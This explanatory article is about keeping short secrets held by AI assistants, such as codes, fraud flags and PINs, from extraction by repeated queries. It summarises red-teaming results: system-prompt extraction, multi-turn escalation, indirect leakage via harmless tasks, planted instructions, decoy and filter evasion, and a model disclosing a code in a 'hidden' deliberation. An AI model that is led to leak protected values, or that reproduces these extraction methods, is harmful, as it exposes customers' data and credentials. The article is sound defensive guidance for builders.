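# Protecting short secrets held by AI systems against extraction through repeated queries

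## What a short secret is and how questions can uncover it

A short secret is a hidden value from a small set of possible values. PINs, six-digit login codes and weak passwords are short secrets, and so is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank suspects a customer of fraud. AI systems now hold many such values. A chat assistant may need a code to verify a customer's identity, or a customer's record to answer a question about a bill. Because the set of possible values is small, anyone who can write to the assistant can work out the secret by asking often or cleverly enough, without breaking into any computer.

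A cryptographic key, the long random number that software uses to encrypt data, is much harder to guess than a short secret. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so a script making one guess per second can try them all in under twelve days. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, according to *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, the notice with which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the AES encryption standard in 2001. NIST calculated that a hypothetical machine able to search all 7.2 × 10^16 keys of the older DES standard every second would need roughly 149 trillion years to crack a 128-bit key.

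The cutoff for a "short" secret is partly a convention. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current US rules for login systems, requires at least six decimal digits for the codes that a service sends to a customer's phone. If such a code has fewer than 64 bits, the service must also limit consecutive failed attempts. Six digits come to about 20 bits, far below that threshold. Passwords are harder to classify because people choose them. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* contrasts passwords with keys, which users don't choose and which typically have at least 112 bits of entropy, or uncertainty. An attacker with a list of the 10,000 most popular passwords needs at most 10,000 guesses to find any password on it, even one with twelve characters.

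From here on, the secret means the value to protect. A candidate is a value that the secret could still have, given what the attacker knows. The guard is the whole system that holds or checks the secret, including the AI model and all the code around it. A query is one message or submission to the guard.

### Two examples: a code and a flag

A bank's customer-service assistant changes the phone number on an account only after receiving a six-digit code that the bank gave to the account's owner. The bank picks the code at random, so all million values are equally likely. An attacker who does not own the account wants the code.

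The same assistant can look up whether an account is under fraud review. This secret is a flag, meaning it has only two possible values. The attacker may well be the account's owner, who is entitled to discuss the account with the assistant and wants to know whether the bank has noticed anything. A cap of five guesses protects the code fairly well but does almost nothing to protect the flag, because a blind guess already has a decent chance of being right and a single revealing reply is enough to give the answer away.

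### The parts of the assistant, and where the secret sits

These AI systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one fragment at a time. It usually picks each fragment with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

The system prompt comes before the customer's first message and contains the operator's standing instructions and background information. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, give as examples a rule to answer only questions about billing, and the current date. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the labels marking text as "system" or "user" are conventions, and that the model takes in everything as one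 stream and has to infer which parts have priority. The model therefore has a trained tendency to follow an instruction never to reveal the code, but no built-in mechanism enforces that instruction.

The model can also make a tool call. It writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary program code carries it out (for example, by looking up a row in the customer database), and the result comes back to the model as more text. An output filter can change or block the model's text before it reaches the customer. In the competition that Debenedetti and colleagues organised, teams tried to protect secrets in system prompts and steal other teams' secrets. Each defence could include two filters, one made of program code and the other a separate call to a language model.

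The secret can be in several parts of this system. If it is in the system prompt, the model reads it as plain text at every turn. Conversation memory works similarly, and includes both earlier messages and the files where always-on assistants keep credentials and personal details. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) notes that these files become part of the model's context, the text it reads before it writes.

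A secret can also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. There is then no line of text to delete. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets this way and then tried to extract them. Weights are a poor place for a customer's code, which differs from account to account, but a hidden test answer could easily end up there if it was accidentally included in the training data.

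The remaining place to keep the secret is an outside program, such as a database or a code-checking service, that the model reaches only through tool calls. The secret's safety then depends largely on what the tool returns. If a lookup returns the entire customer record, including the fraud flag, the flag enters the model's context, and storing it in a database no longer protects it.

### Two ways to reach the secret

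An attacker can uncover the secret by submitting guesses to something that checks them, even if the model never misbehaves. In the bank example, the attacker types a code, and the assistant's identity check accepts or rejects it.

The other way is to get the model to produce something that depends on the secret. In the simplest case, the model prints the secret itself, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues achieved with 296 of 363 models. Their secret was a random string of 16 letters and digits, which is far too long to guess, so length does not protect a secret against this method. The output can also depend on the secret much more weakly. Fairoze and colleagues found that models which refused every direct request still revealed short numbers through harmless tasks such as writing lists of numbers, apparently because the protected number appeared too rarely.

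For this reason, "reply" has to cover everything the asker can observe after a query: the wording, the length of the answer, a refusal, a delay, or a transfer to a human. If the assistant handles most customers' refunds itself but passes customers flagged for review to a specialist, anyone can find out whether they are flagged by asking for a refund, however the message is worded.

The two routes can overlap, because a model that confirms or denies guesses is itself a checker, possibly one the builder overlooked. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct every model in their audit not to confirm or deny guesses.

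### A game with a number between 1 and 100

How many queries the attacker needs depends on the number of candidates and how much the replies reveal, as a simple game shows.

A friend thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and may answer each guess only with "right" or "wrong". Each wrong guess rules out only one number, so the guesser can do no better than try the numbers one by one, which takes 100 guesses at worst and about 50 on average. Submitting candidates one after another until the checker accepts one is called exhaustive guessing.

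Now the friend also has to answer "higher" or "lower". The guesser starts with 50 and hears "higher", which rules out half the numbers. The next guesses are 75 (lower), 62 (higher), 68 (higher), 71 (higher) and 73 (lower), which leave only 72. The number of candidates falls from 100 to 50, 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1. Seven guesses are always enough, and the average is just under six.

The second round uses adaptive querying, which means choosing each query based on earlier replies. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) distinguish adaptive attacks on language models, which update their queries based on the model's responses, from non-adaptive attacks, which use a fixed set of queries.

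Getting down to seven guesses takes both informative replies and a guesser who uses them to choose the next guess. If the friend answers only "right" or "wrong", choosing guesses cleverly doesn't help, because a wrong guess of 50 gives no hint about where to look next. If the friend answers "higher" or "lower" but the guesser must write down every guess in advance, the guesser still needs 50 guesses, one for every second number, to be sure of identifying the answer. With real models, adapting helps less reliably than in the game. Fairoze and colleagues nearly doubled their recovery of four-digit numbers from one model by fitting each prompt to the digits they had already found, but gained nothing from doing so with another.

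The unit for this kind of uncertainty is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and the answer to a yes-or-no question removes at most one bit on average. For a set of equally likely candidates, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the set's size, which is how many times one must halve the set to reach a single candidate. Each decimal digit adds about 3.32 bits, so a six-digit code has about 19.9 bits (log2 of 1,000,000). The fraud flag has at most one bit, and less if the attacker has good reason to expect one of the two answers.

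| Secret | Candidates | Bits | Most guesses needed, "right or wrong" | Most guesses needed, "higher or lower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 7 |
| Six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 129 |

The bottom row shows that a key no machine could find by trial could be found within 129 guesses if the checker answered "higher" or "lower". A secret's size protects it from guessing only as long as the replies reveal nothing more than whether a guess is right. Few people would deliberately build a code checker that gives such hints, but an error message that shows which digit is wrong has a similar effect, as does an assistant that agrees to play a guessing game about the code.

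### What the attacker can do

The attacker is a customer of the bank, or someone who can pass for one. The attacker can send messages, submit codes, and read and time the replies, and can use a script to repeat all of this many times. The attacker in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues is in much the same position, able to switch languages, spread an attempt over several messages and react to refusals, but not to access the model's weights. Fairoze and colleagues also limit their attacker to the text an ordinary user receives, without the probabilities the model uses to pick its words.

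These powers are modest, but the attacker can also practise beforehand. If the bank's assistant runs on a publicly available model, the attacker can set up a copy of the situation with invented secrets and study how the replies vary with the secret before writing to the bank. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoders this way, and only the company that provides the model could have noticed the practice queries. Their attacker has to know the secret's length, which is no obstacle when the bank asks for "your six-digit code". Similarly, teams in the 2024 competition could try out each defence freely with random secrets before facing a fixed secret with a limited number of scored attempts.

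Finally, the attacker may hold many accounts, or work with other people who do. If the guard allows five guesses per asker and doesn't add them up across askers, an attacker using 2,000 accounts can try 10,000 codes against the same customer, which is one per cent of the possible values. The attacker can also spread a suspicious series of questions across several accounts and pool the replies, so that each conversation looks innocent when the bank examines it alone.

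The attacker cannot read the database, copy the weights or bribe the staff, and so has to ask questions.

### The order of work

A builder who wants to stop this attacker does best to start with where the secret is kept, because a value that never reaches the model cannot appear in its output. The next step is to measure leakage, which is how much the remaining replies reduce the attacker's uncertainty. The builder can use that measurement to set the attempt limit, which caps queries or failed guesses, and the strictness of output gating, the rule outside the model that decides which replies may leave the guard and in what form. Flags need separate treatment because a single reply can give one away before any cap takes effect. Query auditing comes next, where each query is examined together with earlier queries and replies to decide whether to answer it. Testing comes last, and the testers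 should know how the guard works and adapt to what it does.

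## Decide whether the model should hold the secret at all

The bank could put the customer's six-digit code in the system prompt and add an instruction never to reveal it. This takes a minute, and the assistant will then refuse most people who ask for the code, but a patient attacker needs only one reply in which the instruction fails.

### Why an instruction is a weak safeguard

The model receives the bank's instruction and the customer's message as one stream of text, and both can influence each word it writes. Each time the model writes a new fragment of text, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier fragment a weight. The weights add up to one, so more weight on the customer's message leaves less for everything else, including the bank's instruction. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared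 successful and failed attacks on three small open models. In the successful attacks, weight had moved from the defensive instruction to the attacker's message, and the shift was already visible at the first fragment of the answer.

The proposed explanation is that attention favours text that matches what the model is about to write, and a request to recite the prompt matches a recitation better than a ban on reciting does. The initial advantage is slight, but the model converts attention scores into attention weights with an exponential function, which widens the gap. The evidence is a correlation, found in models with seven or eight billion parameters that were already old in 2026. It suggested a remedy that worked in the same models, which was to place a trained input after the instruction to pull attention back to it. Only someone with access to the model's weights can train such an input,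 which rules out most builders.

Rewording the system prompt doesn't protect it much. Yang and colleagues rated how much of the prompt each attack revealed, from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 5.3 and 7.1 with four defences that only changed the prompt's text. Two defences that replaced the text with trained numerical inputs brought the average below 2, but the rated quality of ordinary answers fell from 6.0–7.6 to 4.0–5.3.

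A more thorough instruction can even make a secret easier to extract. When Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line instruction to protect a number, their decoder did no better than chance at recovering the digits from harmless replies. Under a long confidentiality policy, the decoder got 64% of the digits right, against 10% for chance. A general request to be discreet gave the decoder no usable signal because it named no particular value to avoid, but an attacker could presumably talk the model out of such a vague rule more easily.

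A model can also reveal a secret while citing the instruction to protect it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues include a transcript in which the attacker asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to deliberate in a section that the user supposedly wouldn't see. There the model wrote that it must never reveal the code, and included the code in the same sentence. It then refused to reveal the code in the part marked as its answer.

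### What repetition does to a small leak

Because the model picks its words with some randomness, the same request can fail 99 times and succeed on the next attempt. Suppose each attempt leaks the code with chance p, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

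| Chance of a leak per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

An attacker could script even the attack in the bottom row. A blind guess at a six-digit code succeeds one time in a million, so an assistant that leaks the code in only 0.01% of conversations gives the attacker a hundred times better odds per attempt. A cap on wrong codes doesn't limit these conversations, because the attacker submits no code until the model has supplied one. The model may sometimes invent a false code, but a code that recurs across separate conversations is probably either real or a deliberate decoy, and submitting it once shows which.

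The formula assumes that attempts don't affect one another, but within a single conversation they do, because the model rereads everything said so far, including its own replies. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on ten models. Each model answered questions about news, law, medicine or finance, using a system prompt that contained instructions and two documents. The first attempt to extract any of this succeeded 17.7% of the time. The second attempt, which repeated the demand and claimed that the model had forgotten an earlier order, succeeded 86.2% of the time. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

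Some of that jump comes from the stronger wording of the second message. In a smaller comparison, Agarwal and colleagues drew both messages from the same set of wordings, and the rate still rose from 17.3% to 47.2%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have stayed near 17%. These percentages are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024, but current models still reread the conversation in the same way.

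Agarwal and colleagues combined all their defences that needed no access to the model's weights. This reduced the second-message rate to an average of 5.3% for the seven closed models, but the rate stayed near 60% for the three open ones. By the formula, if a system leaks in 5.3% of fresh conversations, an attacker has a better than even chance of extracting the secret within thirteen conversations.

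Attempts can also fail to be independent in ways that help the defender. If the operator turns the randomness off, repeating a message mostly produces the same refusal, so the attacker has to find new wordings. An operator who notices the attack can block the account. Some systems may also have no weakness that a given attacker can find, so p is zero for that attacker and repetition doesn't help.

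### Forty-four defences and 1,200 applications

The 2024 competition run by Debenedetti and colleagues shows both effects. The secret was a random string of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B, both long since superseded. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted 72 defences in total. The organisers accepted the 44 that left the model able to do ordinary work, since a model that refuses every request keeps the secret but is useless. In the scored round, an attacking team could earn 1,050 points for breaking a defence, minus 50 for each chat it opened against that defence, so teams had a reason to open few chats.

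Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret, and 5,461 of the 137,063 recorded chats (4%) succeeded. Chats with four to seven attacker messages succeeded more often than those with only one (about 11% compared with about 3%), although teams may also have kept talking because they were already making progress.

The 4% average is a poor guide to any one defence. Each pairing of an attacking team with a defence involved 116 chats on average. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, about 99% of the pairings should have ended in success, but only roughly half did (610 of 1,186). Some defences were presumably much harder to break than others, some pairings had few chats, and many chats reused an opening message that had already failed. A builder therefore shouldn't take p from an average over other people's systems.

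All three winning defences used decoys, which are false secrets placed in the prompt for the model to give away. They slowed attackers down, but the decoys never changed, so the winning attackers recognised them because the same strings came up however a request was phrased, and told the model to ignore them. Most defences also filtered the model's output, and attackers got past the filters by having the model write the secret in an altered form. Some teams could also confirm a guess without using one of the ten official ones, because the defence's reply changed when the output contained the true secret.

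Decoys can be more useful to a bank than they could be to the teams. An honest customer has practically no chance of typing a decoy code by accident, so a decoy entered at the code check is strong evidence of an attack. This works even if the system prompt contains only decoys and the real code is stored elsewhere.

Deployed products protect their prompts no better than competition entries do. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each attack message ten times. When an application's developer could not confirm a leak, the team counted it only if at least seven of the ten attempts returned consistent text and two researchers agreed. They found that 1,064 applications (89%) leaked system-prompt content, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

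The seven-in-ten rule makes sense for establishing that a text is the system prompt, but it is much too strict for measuring what an attacker could extract. An application that printed its prompt once in ten tries would have passed as secure unless its developer confirmed the leak, so the true share of leaky applications is probably higher. Still, the leaked material was mostly the application's instructions. Only 1.6% of the leaking applications, about 17, exposed credentials such as access keys.

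About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure, so such instructions often fail. Measuring how much they help would require the same figure for the 136 applications that didn't leak.

The most capable models of 2026 reliably refuse plain requests. Fairoze and colleagues made 160 direct attempts on eight commercial models and got no secrets, though a model that leaks 1% of the time would still have a one-in-five chance of leaking nothing in 160 attempts. The direct attempts also don't measure resistance to indirect methods. Using harmless tasks, Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the same eight models. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues broke most of the models in their audit by changing tactics after each refusal. Indirect leaks aren't universal, since two of the eight models that Fairoze and colleagues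 tested, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked above chance when the secret had four or more digits. But a builder can hardly rely on that, because the stronger models tended to leak more.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Repetition also does damage when nobody is attacking. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that remember personal facts and write messages for their users. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, from income to illnesses, and gave models tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Every fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. A separate model then checked which facts each message stated outright, so hints and partial disclosures didn't count.

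After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts where they didn't belong. After 40 tasks the share was 9.6%, and when the researchers generated five messages for each task instead of one, it reached 25.1%. If every fact had had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each of the five rounds, the formula would give about 40%. The actual share was lower because some facts leaked repeatedly and others hardly at all. The average leak rate across a customer's record can therefore be low even when one field leaks almost every time.

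Stricter privacy instructions reduced the improper disclosures, but GPT-5 then also left out more of the facts that the task required. Across models, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of violations, at 14.8%, and included only 44% of the necessary facts. (Both models are now more than a year old.)

Training can work better than instructions, at least on a small scale. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept violations on the same benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained four-billion-parameter model. But according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering private details, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

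Another experiment in *CIMemories* is the most useful for a builder. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added facts that the model should withhold. Violations rose steadily, but the model conveyed the same share of necessary facts, so the extra facts added opportunities to leak without helping with the task.

### Keeping the code away from the model

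The first choice is therefore to leave the secret out of everything the model reads. To change a phone number, the assistant needs to know whether the customer has passed the identity check, but it doesn't need the code itself. Developers put many secrets in prompts only because it is convenient. In one travel-planning application that Yang and colleagues examined, the developer pasted the access key for a map service into the system prompt so that the model could request routes. The program that carries out the model's tool calls could have added the key instead. Likewise, a lookup for a billing question should return only the bill.

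An ordinary program should hold the code instead of the model. It takes the customer's guess, compares it with the stored value, and returns only "accept" or "reject". No wording can make the program print the code, because it has no function that does so. In the 2024 competition, teams submitted their guesses to a separate checker of this kind, which allowed ten per defence. With tens of billions of possible strings, guessing alone was hopeless. The successful teams got the secret from the model, which had it in its prompt.

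Separating the checker from the model works only if the program also controls what happens after the check. Suppose the checker returns "reject", but the tool that changes phone numbers runs whenever the model calls it. The attacker can then ignore the code and try to get the model to act as if the check had passed. So the program should record the result itself, and the phone-number tool should rely on that record, not on the model's output. The program should also take the account number from the session where it can. If the model fills it in, an attacker may get it to test codes against other people's accounts. Users should preferably type the code into a form field outside the chat, because a correct code typed into the conversation would stay in the model's context and perhaps in its long-term memory.

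The model needs some private information to do its job, such as a customer's bill when the customer asks about it. The bank can load that information after the customer has logged in, so that the context contains nothing about the account while a stranger could be typing. The model can then leak the bill only to the person entitled to see it. *Authorization Before Context* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose memories leak from one audience to another, states this rule in its title.

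That protection ends if other people's text also reaches the model. Fairoze and colleagues built a personal assistant that held its user's nine-digit US Social Security number, then planted instructions in text the assistant read. The instructions made a feature of its output depend on the digits. They recovered the complete number in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Logging in also doesn't protect the fraud flag, because the bank wants to hide it from the account's owner, so the flag has to stay out of the model's context in every conversation with a customer.

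The bank can also limit the damage by letting the code expire, for example after ten minutes or a single use. A code that leaks after that is worthless, and an attacker who has worked out three digits has to start again when the bank issues a new one. Expiry does much less against blind guessing. An attacker who never repeats a guess has an even chance of finding an unchanging code after 500,000 guesses, and changing the code before every guess raises that number by only 39%, to about 693,000. A fraud flag can't expire on schedule, because it records a fact about the account that the bank doesn't choose.

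### Why hashing does not rescue a six-digit code

The bank could store only a hash of the code, as websites do with passwords. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the input from the output. When a customer types a guess, the bank would hash it and compare the two hashes. Someone who steals the hash of a long random key learns nothing useful from it.

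The thief can find a six-digit code without reversing the hash, by hashing 000000, then 000001 and so on until the result matches the stolen hash. This takes at most a million trials, and an ordinary laptop can compute more than a million fast hashes per second. The bank's attempt limit doesn't apply because the thief does this offline.

The usual improvements delay the thief only a little. A salt is a random value that the program mixes into each code before hashing, so that nobody can prepare one table of hashes for all accounts. But the program has to store the salt to check guesses, and if the salt leaks with the hash, the thief can include it in each of the million trials. A deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second per trial extends the search to 28 hours on one processor core, or 17 minutes on a hundred. Mixing in a long random key that the bank stores elsewhere does work,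 because the thief would then have to guess the key as well.

For the same reason, putting a hash of the code in the system prompt instead of the code itself is pointless. If the prompt leaks, an attacker can recover the code from its hash in one second, and a fraud flag from its hash in two trials. The model would also need a tool to hash the customer's guess, and that tool could do the comparison itself.

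### When the model has to know

In some applications, the model needs the secret to do its work. A sales assistant, for example, may need access to the lowest price the company will accept. AG2's *Prompt Leakage Probing* (2024), a testing tool, uses the example of an assistant for a fictional car company that draws on confidential pricing strategies. The company could give the lowest acceptable price to a separate program that accepts or rejects offers, and have the model only word the replies. The assistant would then negotiate somewhat less well, because the model couldn't use the limit to decide when to hold firm or offer free servicing.

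It would also protect less than one might expect. As in the number game, each answer to a question like "would you take 25,000?" shows whether the limit is higher or lower. If the limit lies between 20,000 and 30,000 in steps of 100, a customer can find it with seven such questions, even if the program never discloses the number. The company does better if an accepted offer binds the customer, which makes probing expensive. It can also set a separate limit for each conversation, somewhat above the true minimum, and give the model only that. If that limit leaks, the company loses part of its margin on one sale.

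A program can check a final answer against the answer key, but an AI tutor commenting on a step in a student's working needs to follow the whole solution. Without the key, the tutor gives vaguer hints and makes more mistakes. Removing the key also may not keep the answer from the student, because a capable model can solve most school exercises by itself. The key is worth protecting mainly where the marks count, and there the school can keep the marking in a separate program. For practice problems, the school can load the solution only after the student has handed in an attempt.

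In guessing games the model has to know the word to answer questions about it, and in some, such as the online game Gandalf, the goal is to get the model to reveal it. A word in the prompt also affects the model's other writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories with a secret word in their system prompt and an instruction not to mention it. In a test with two options, where chance is 50%, guessers working from Claude Opus 4.6's stories chose correctly 78% of the time. When the models were told to avoid every association with the word, the figure fell to 25% for Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. The stories still leaked the word, because anyone who knew about that instruction and reversed each guess would have been right 75% and 91% of the time.

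Naming the exact word without options was much harder. Guessers managed it within 20 rounds for 14 of 30 words with Opus 4.6 and for one of 30 with GPT-5.4. A game designer can use this difference by drawing the word from a large vocabulary and choosing a new one for every game. The designer could also keep the word from the model and have a program answer from a prepared table of yes-or-no facts, but the game could then handle only the questions someone had anticipated.

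## Measure how much each reply reveals

Once the code sits in a separate program, the attacker can learn about it only from the program's replies. How much they can learn depends on the number of different ways the exchange can go, and a counting argument uses that number to limit the attacker's chance of finding the code.

### Counting transcripts

The transcript is the full sequence of queries and replies in an attack. Suppose that the guard's reply depends only on the query and the secret, and that the attacker follows a fixed plan, in which the replies so far determine the next query. Then two attacks can differ only because the secrets differ. At the end of each transcript the plan names one candidate. If L different transcripts are possible, the plan can name at most L candidates in total, and it fails for every other secret. With N equally likely values, the chance of success is at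 most

L / N.

A randomized plan does no better, because it is a mixture of fixed plans and the limit holds for each of them. The limit also holds however much computing power the attacker has.

If the values are not equally likely, the chance is at most L times the probability of the most likely value before the attack starts. Suppose a bank lets customers choose their own codes and one customer in 200 picks the most popular code. With six possible transcripts, the limit is 3%, compared with six in a million for random codes.

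Both the wording and the timing of a reply count towards L. If the program answers every wrong code with "reject" but takes longer over some than others, an attacker who times the replies can distinguish two kinds of rejection.

### The six-digit code under four kinds of reply

An attacker who asks k questions of the form "is it X?" hears "yes" to one of them or to none, so there are L = k + 1 possible outcomes. Five questions give the attacker a six in a million chance of identifying the secret. This includes the chance that a blind guess after five rejections is correct, though the attacker would need another attempt to submit it.

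Questions of the form "is it above X?" can split the remaining candidates at every reply, so L = 2^k. Nineteen questions allow 524,288 transcripts, which gives the attacker at most a 52% chance of success. Twenty allow 1,048,576, which is more than the number of codes, and the halving strategy from the number game then always succeeds.

A checker that marks every digit as right or wrong reveals a six-digit code in nine queries. The attacker submits 000000, then 111111, and so on up to 888888. The marks show where each digit occurs, and any position never marked right must hold a 9. After k queries, each position has k + 1 possible histories (marked right at one of the k queries, or never), so six positions give L = (k + 1)^6. For k = 9, L is exactly a million, the number of possible codes.

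Some checkers reveal how many leading digits are correct. A program that compares codes digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch can reveal this through its response time, even if it only replies "reject". The attacker tries up to nine values for the first digit, keeps the right one and moves on to the second, so finding all six digits takes at most 6 × 9 = 54 queries. Because the attacker keeps the digits already found, the count never falls from one query to the next. There are 462 sequences of five counts from 0 to 6 that never fall, so L = 462 after five queries.

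| Reply | Transcripts after 5 queries | Best chance after 5 queries | Queries to be sure of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 6 | 0.0006% | 999,999 |
| Yes or no to "is it above X?" | 32 | 0.0032% | 20 |
| Number of correct leading digits | 462 | 0.046% | 54 |
| Right or wrong for each digit | 46,656 | 4.7% | 9 |

The two middle rows rank in the opposite order in the last two columns. Over five queries, the count of leading digits helps the attacker about fourteen times as much as the halving question, but over a long attack the halving question helps more. A builder therefore can't rank kinds of reply by danger without knowing how many queries the guard will allow.

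### Why "yes or no" is no guarantee

The attacks in the first two rows both get yes-or-no replies, but one takes 20 queries and the other almost a million because their replies leak different amounts of information. When the secret fully determines the reply, the average leakage in bits equals the attacker's uncertainty about the reply. If the secret is a random six-digit code, the answer to "is it X?" is "yes" one time in a million, so the attacker can almost always predict the reply, which leaks about 0.00002 bits on average. A question whose answer is "yes" for half the candidates leaks one bit, about 47,000 times as much.

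The gap shrinks as the set of candidates gets smaller. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) gives a leakage of 0.81 bits for a program that separates one value of a four-value secret from the other three, as the question "is it X?" does when four candidates remain. With two candidates left, the same question leaks a full bit. The leakage of a reply depends on what the attacker already knows, so a figure measured at the start of an attack may be far too low by the end.

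Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leakage by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, rather than by average bits. The two measures can give very different results. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares a password checker with a program that reveals which half of the range the password is in. The checker leaks about zero bits by the average measure and the other program leaks one bit, but both leak one bit by the one-try measure.

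Both results are correct, because either reply doubles the attacker's chance from one in a million to two in a million, and doubling the chance counts as one bit. The difference appears only with more queries. After twenty, the chance is 21 in a million with the checker and 100% with the halving question. A builder can see this difference with the one-try measure by applying it to the whole transcript, as the L/N rule does, instead of to a single reply.

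The average can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an assistant prints the entire code in one conversation out of twenty and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaks an average of 19.9/20, or about one bit, per conversation, the same as a halving question. But the attacker has a 5% chance of learning the code from the first conversation, compared with a two-in-a-million chance of guessing it after one halving question. A builder who reported both systems as "one bit per query" would hide this difference.

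### Free text and noisy replies

The L/N rule is of little direct use for a chat assistant's free text. Even a fifty-word answer can take more forms than there are codes, so L exceeds N after one reply and the limit is 100%. A finer version of the rule allows for the fact that most of those forms have nothing to do with the code. It replaces L with a sum over all possible transcripts, in which each transcript contributes the highest probability with which any secret would produce it. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique prove this version.

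If the assistant's words don't depend on the code, the sum is 1 and the attacker can only guess blindly. If the code fully determines every reply, each transcript counts as 1 and the sum is L again. For the assistant that prints the code in one conversation out of twenty, the million transcripts that contain a code count 1/20 each, and the one without a code counts 19/20. The sum is about 50,001, and dividing it by a million gives the 5% from before.

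Nobody can add up these probabilities for every text a language model might write, so a builder must estimate the dependence from samples. Trained decoders like those Fairoze and colleagues used can provide a lower bound on the leakage, since a better decoder might recover more from the same text.

Errors in the replies slow the attacker down, but only modestly. Suppose the assistant answers yes-or-no questions about the code and is right 90% of the time, with each error independent of the others. The uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong is 0.47 bits, so each reply leaks at most about 0.53 bits. The code has 19.9 bits, so an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of it needs at least 38 replies, compared with 20 if every answer were correct.

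A crude attack takes more than 38. The attacker can ask each of the twenty halving questions several times and go with the majority:

| Times each question is asked | Total queries | Chance of getting the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12% |
| 5 | 100 | 84% |
| 7 | 140 | 95% |

The first row is close to the best result possible with twenty queries. Under the finer rule, each reply multiplies the sum by 1.8 (two possible answers at 0.9 each) instead of 2, and 1.8^20 divided by a million is 12.7%. So a 10% error rate raises the number of queries the attack needs from 20 to roughly a hundred, which a script can still send easily.

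If a question always gets the same wrong answer, asking it seven times teaches the attacker no more than asking once, and taking the majority answer doesn't correct the error. The attacker then has to find a different question about the same digits, though with a language model, rewording the original may be enough. Independent errors are least useful for protecting a flag, because every repetition gives the attacker more evidence about the same single bit.

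### A bank's PIN checker and a public leaderboard

Banks learned in 2003 that a device restricted to yes-or-no answers could still reveal its secrets. They checked customers' PINs inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that would only confirm or reject a trial PIN. A corrupt bank programmer could submit trial PINs, but finding a four-digit PIN this way should have taken about 5,000 attempts. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) showed how to do it in an average of 15.

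Many modules computed the PIN by encrypting the account number, which gives digits in base 16 (0 to 9 and A to F), and then using a table to turn these into decimal digits. The weakness was that the caller could supply the table as part of the query. An attacker could supply one that turned every 7 into a 1 and everything else into a 0, then submit the trial PIN 0000. The module would accept it only if the real PIN contained no 7. Ten queries like this reveal which digits the PIN contains, and at most 36 more determine their order.

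The faster version chose each table and trial PIN so that the answer would split the remaining PINs as evenly as possible. In a sample run for the PIN 3491, the number of candidates fell from 10,000 to 4,096, then 1,695, 1,326 and 736, and reached one after thirteen questions. The worst case took 24 questions. By the L/N rule, no yes-or-no attack can guarantee finding every PIN in fewer than fourteen questions, because thirteen answers can distinguish only 2^13, or 8,192, PINs. An average of 15 therefore left little room for improvement. Focardi and Luccio later refined the attack by treating it as an extended game of Mastermind.

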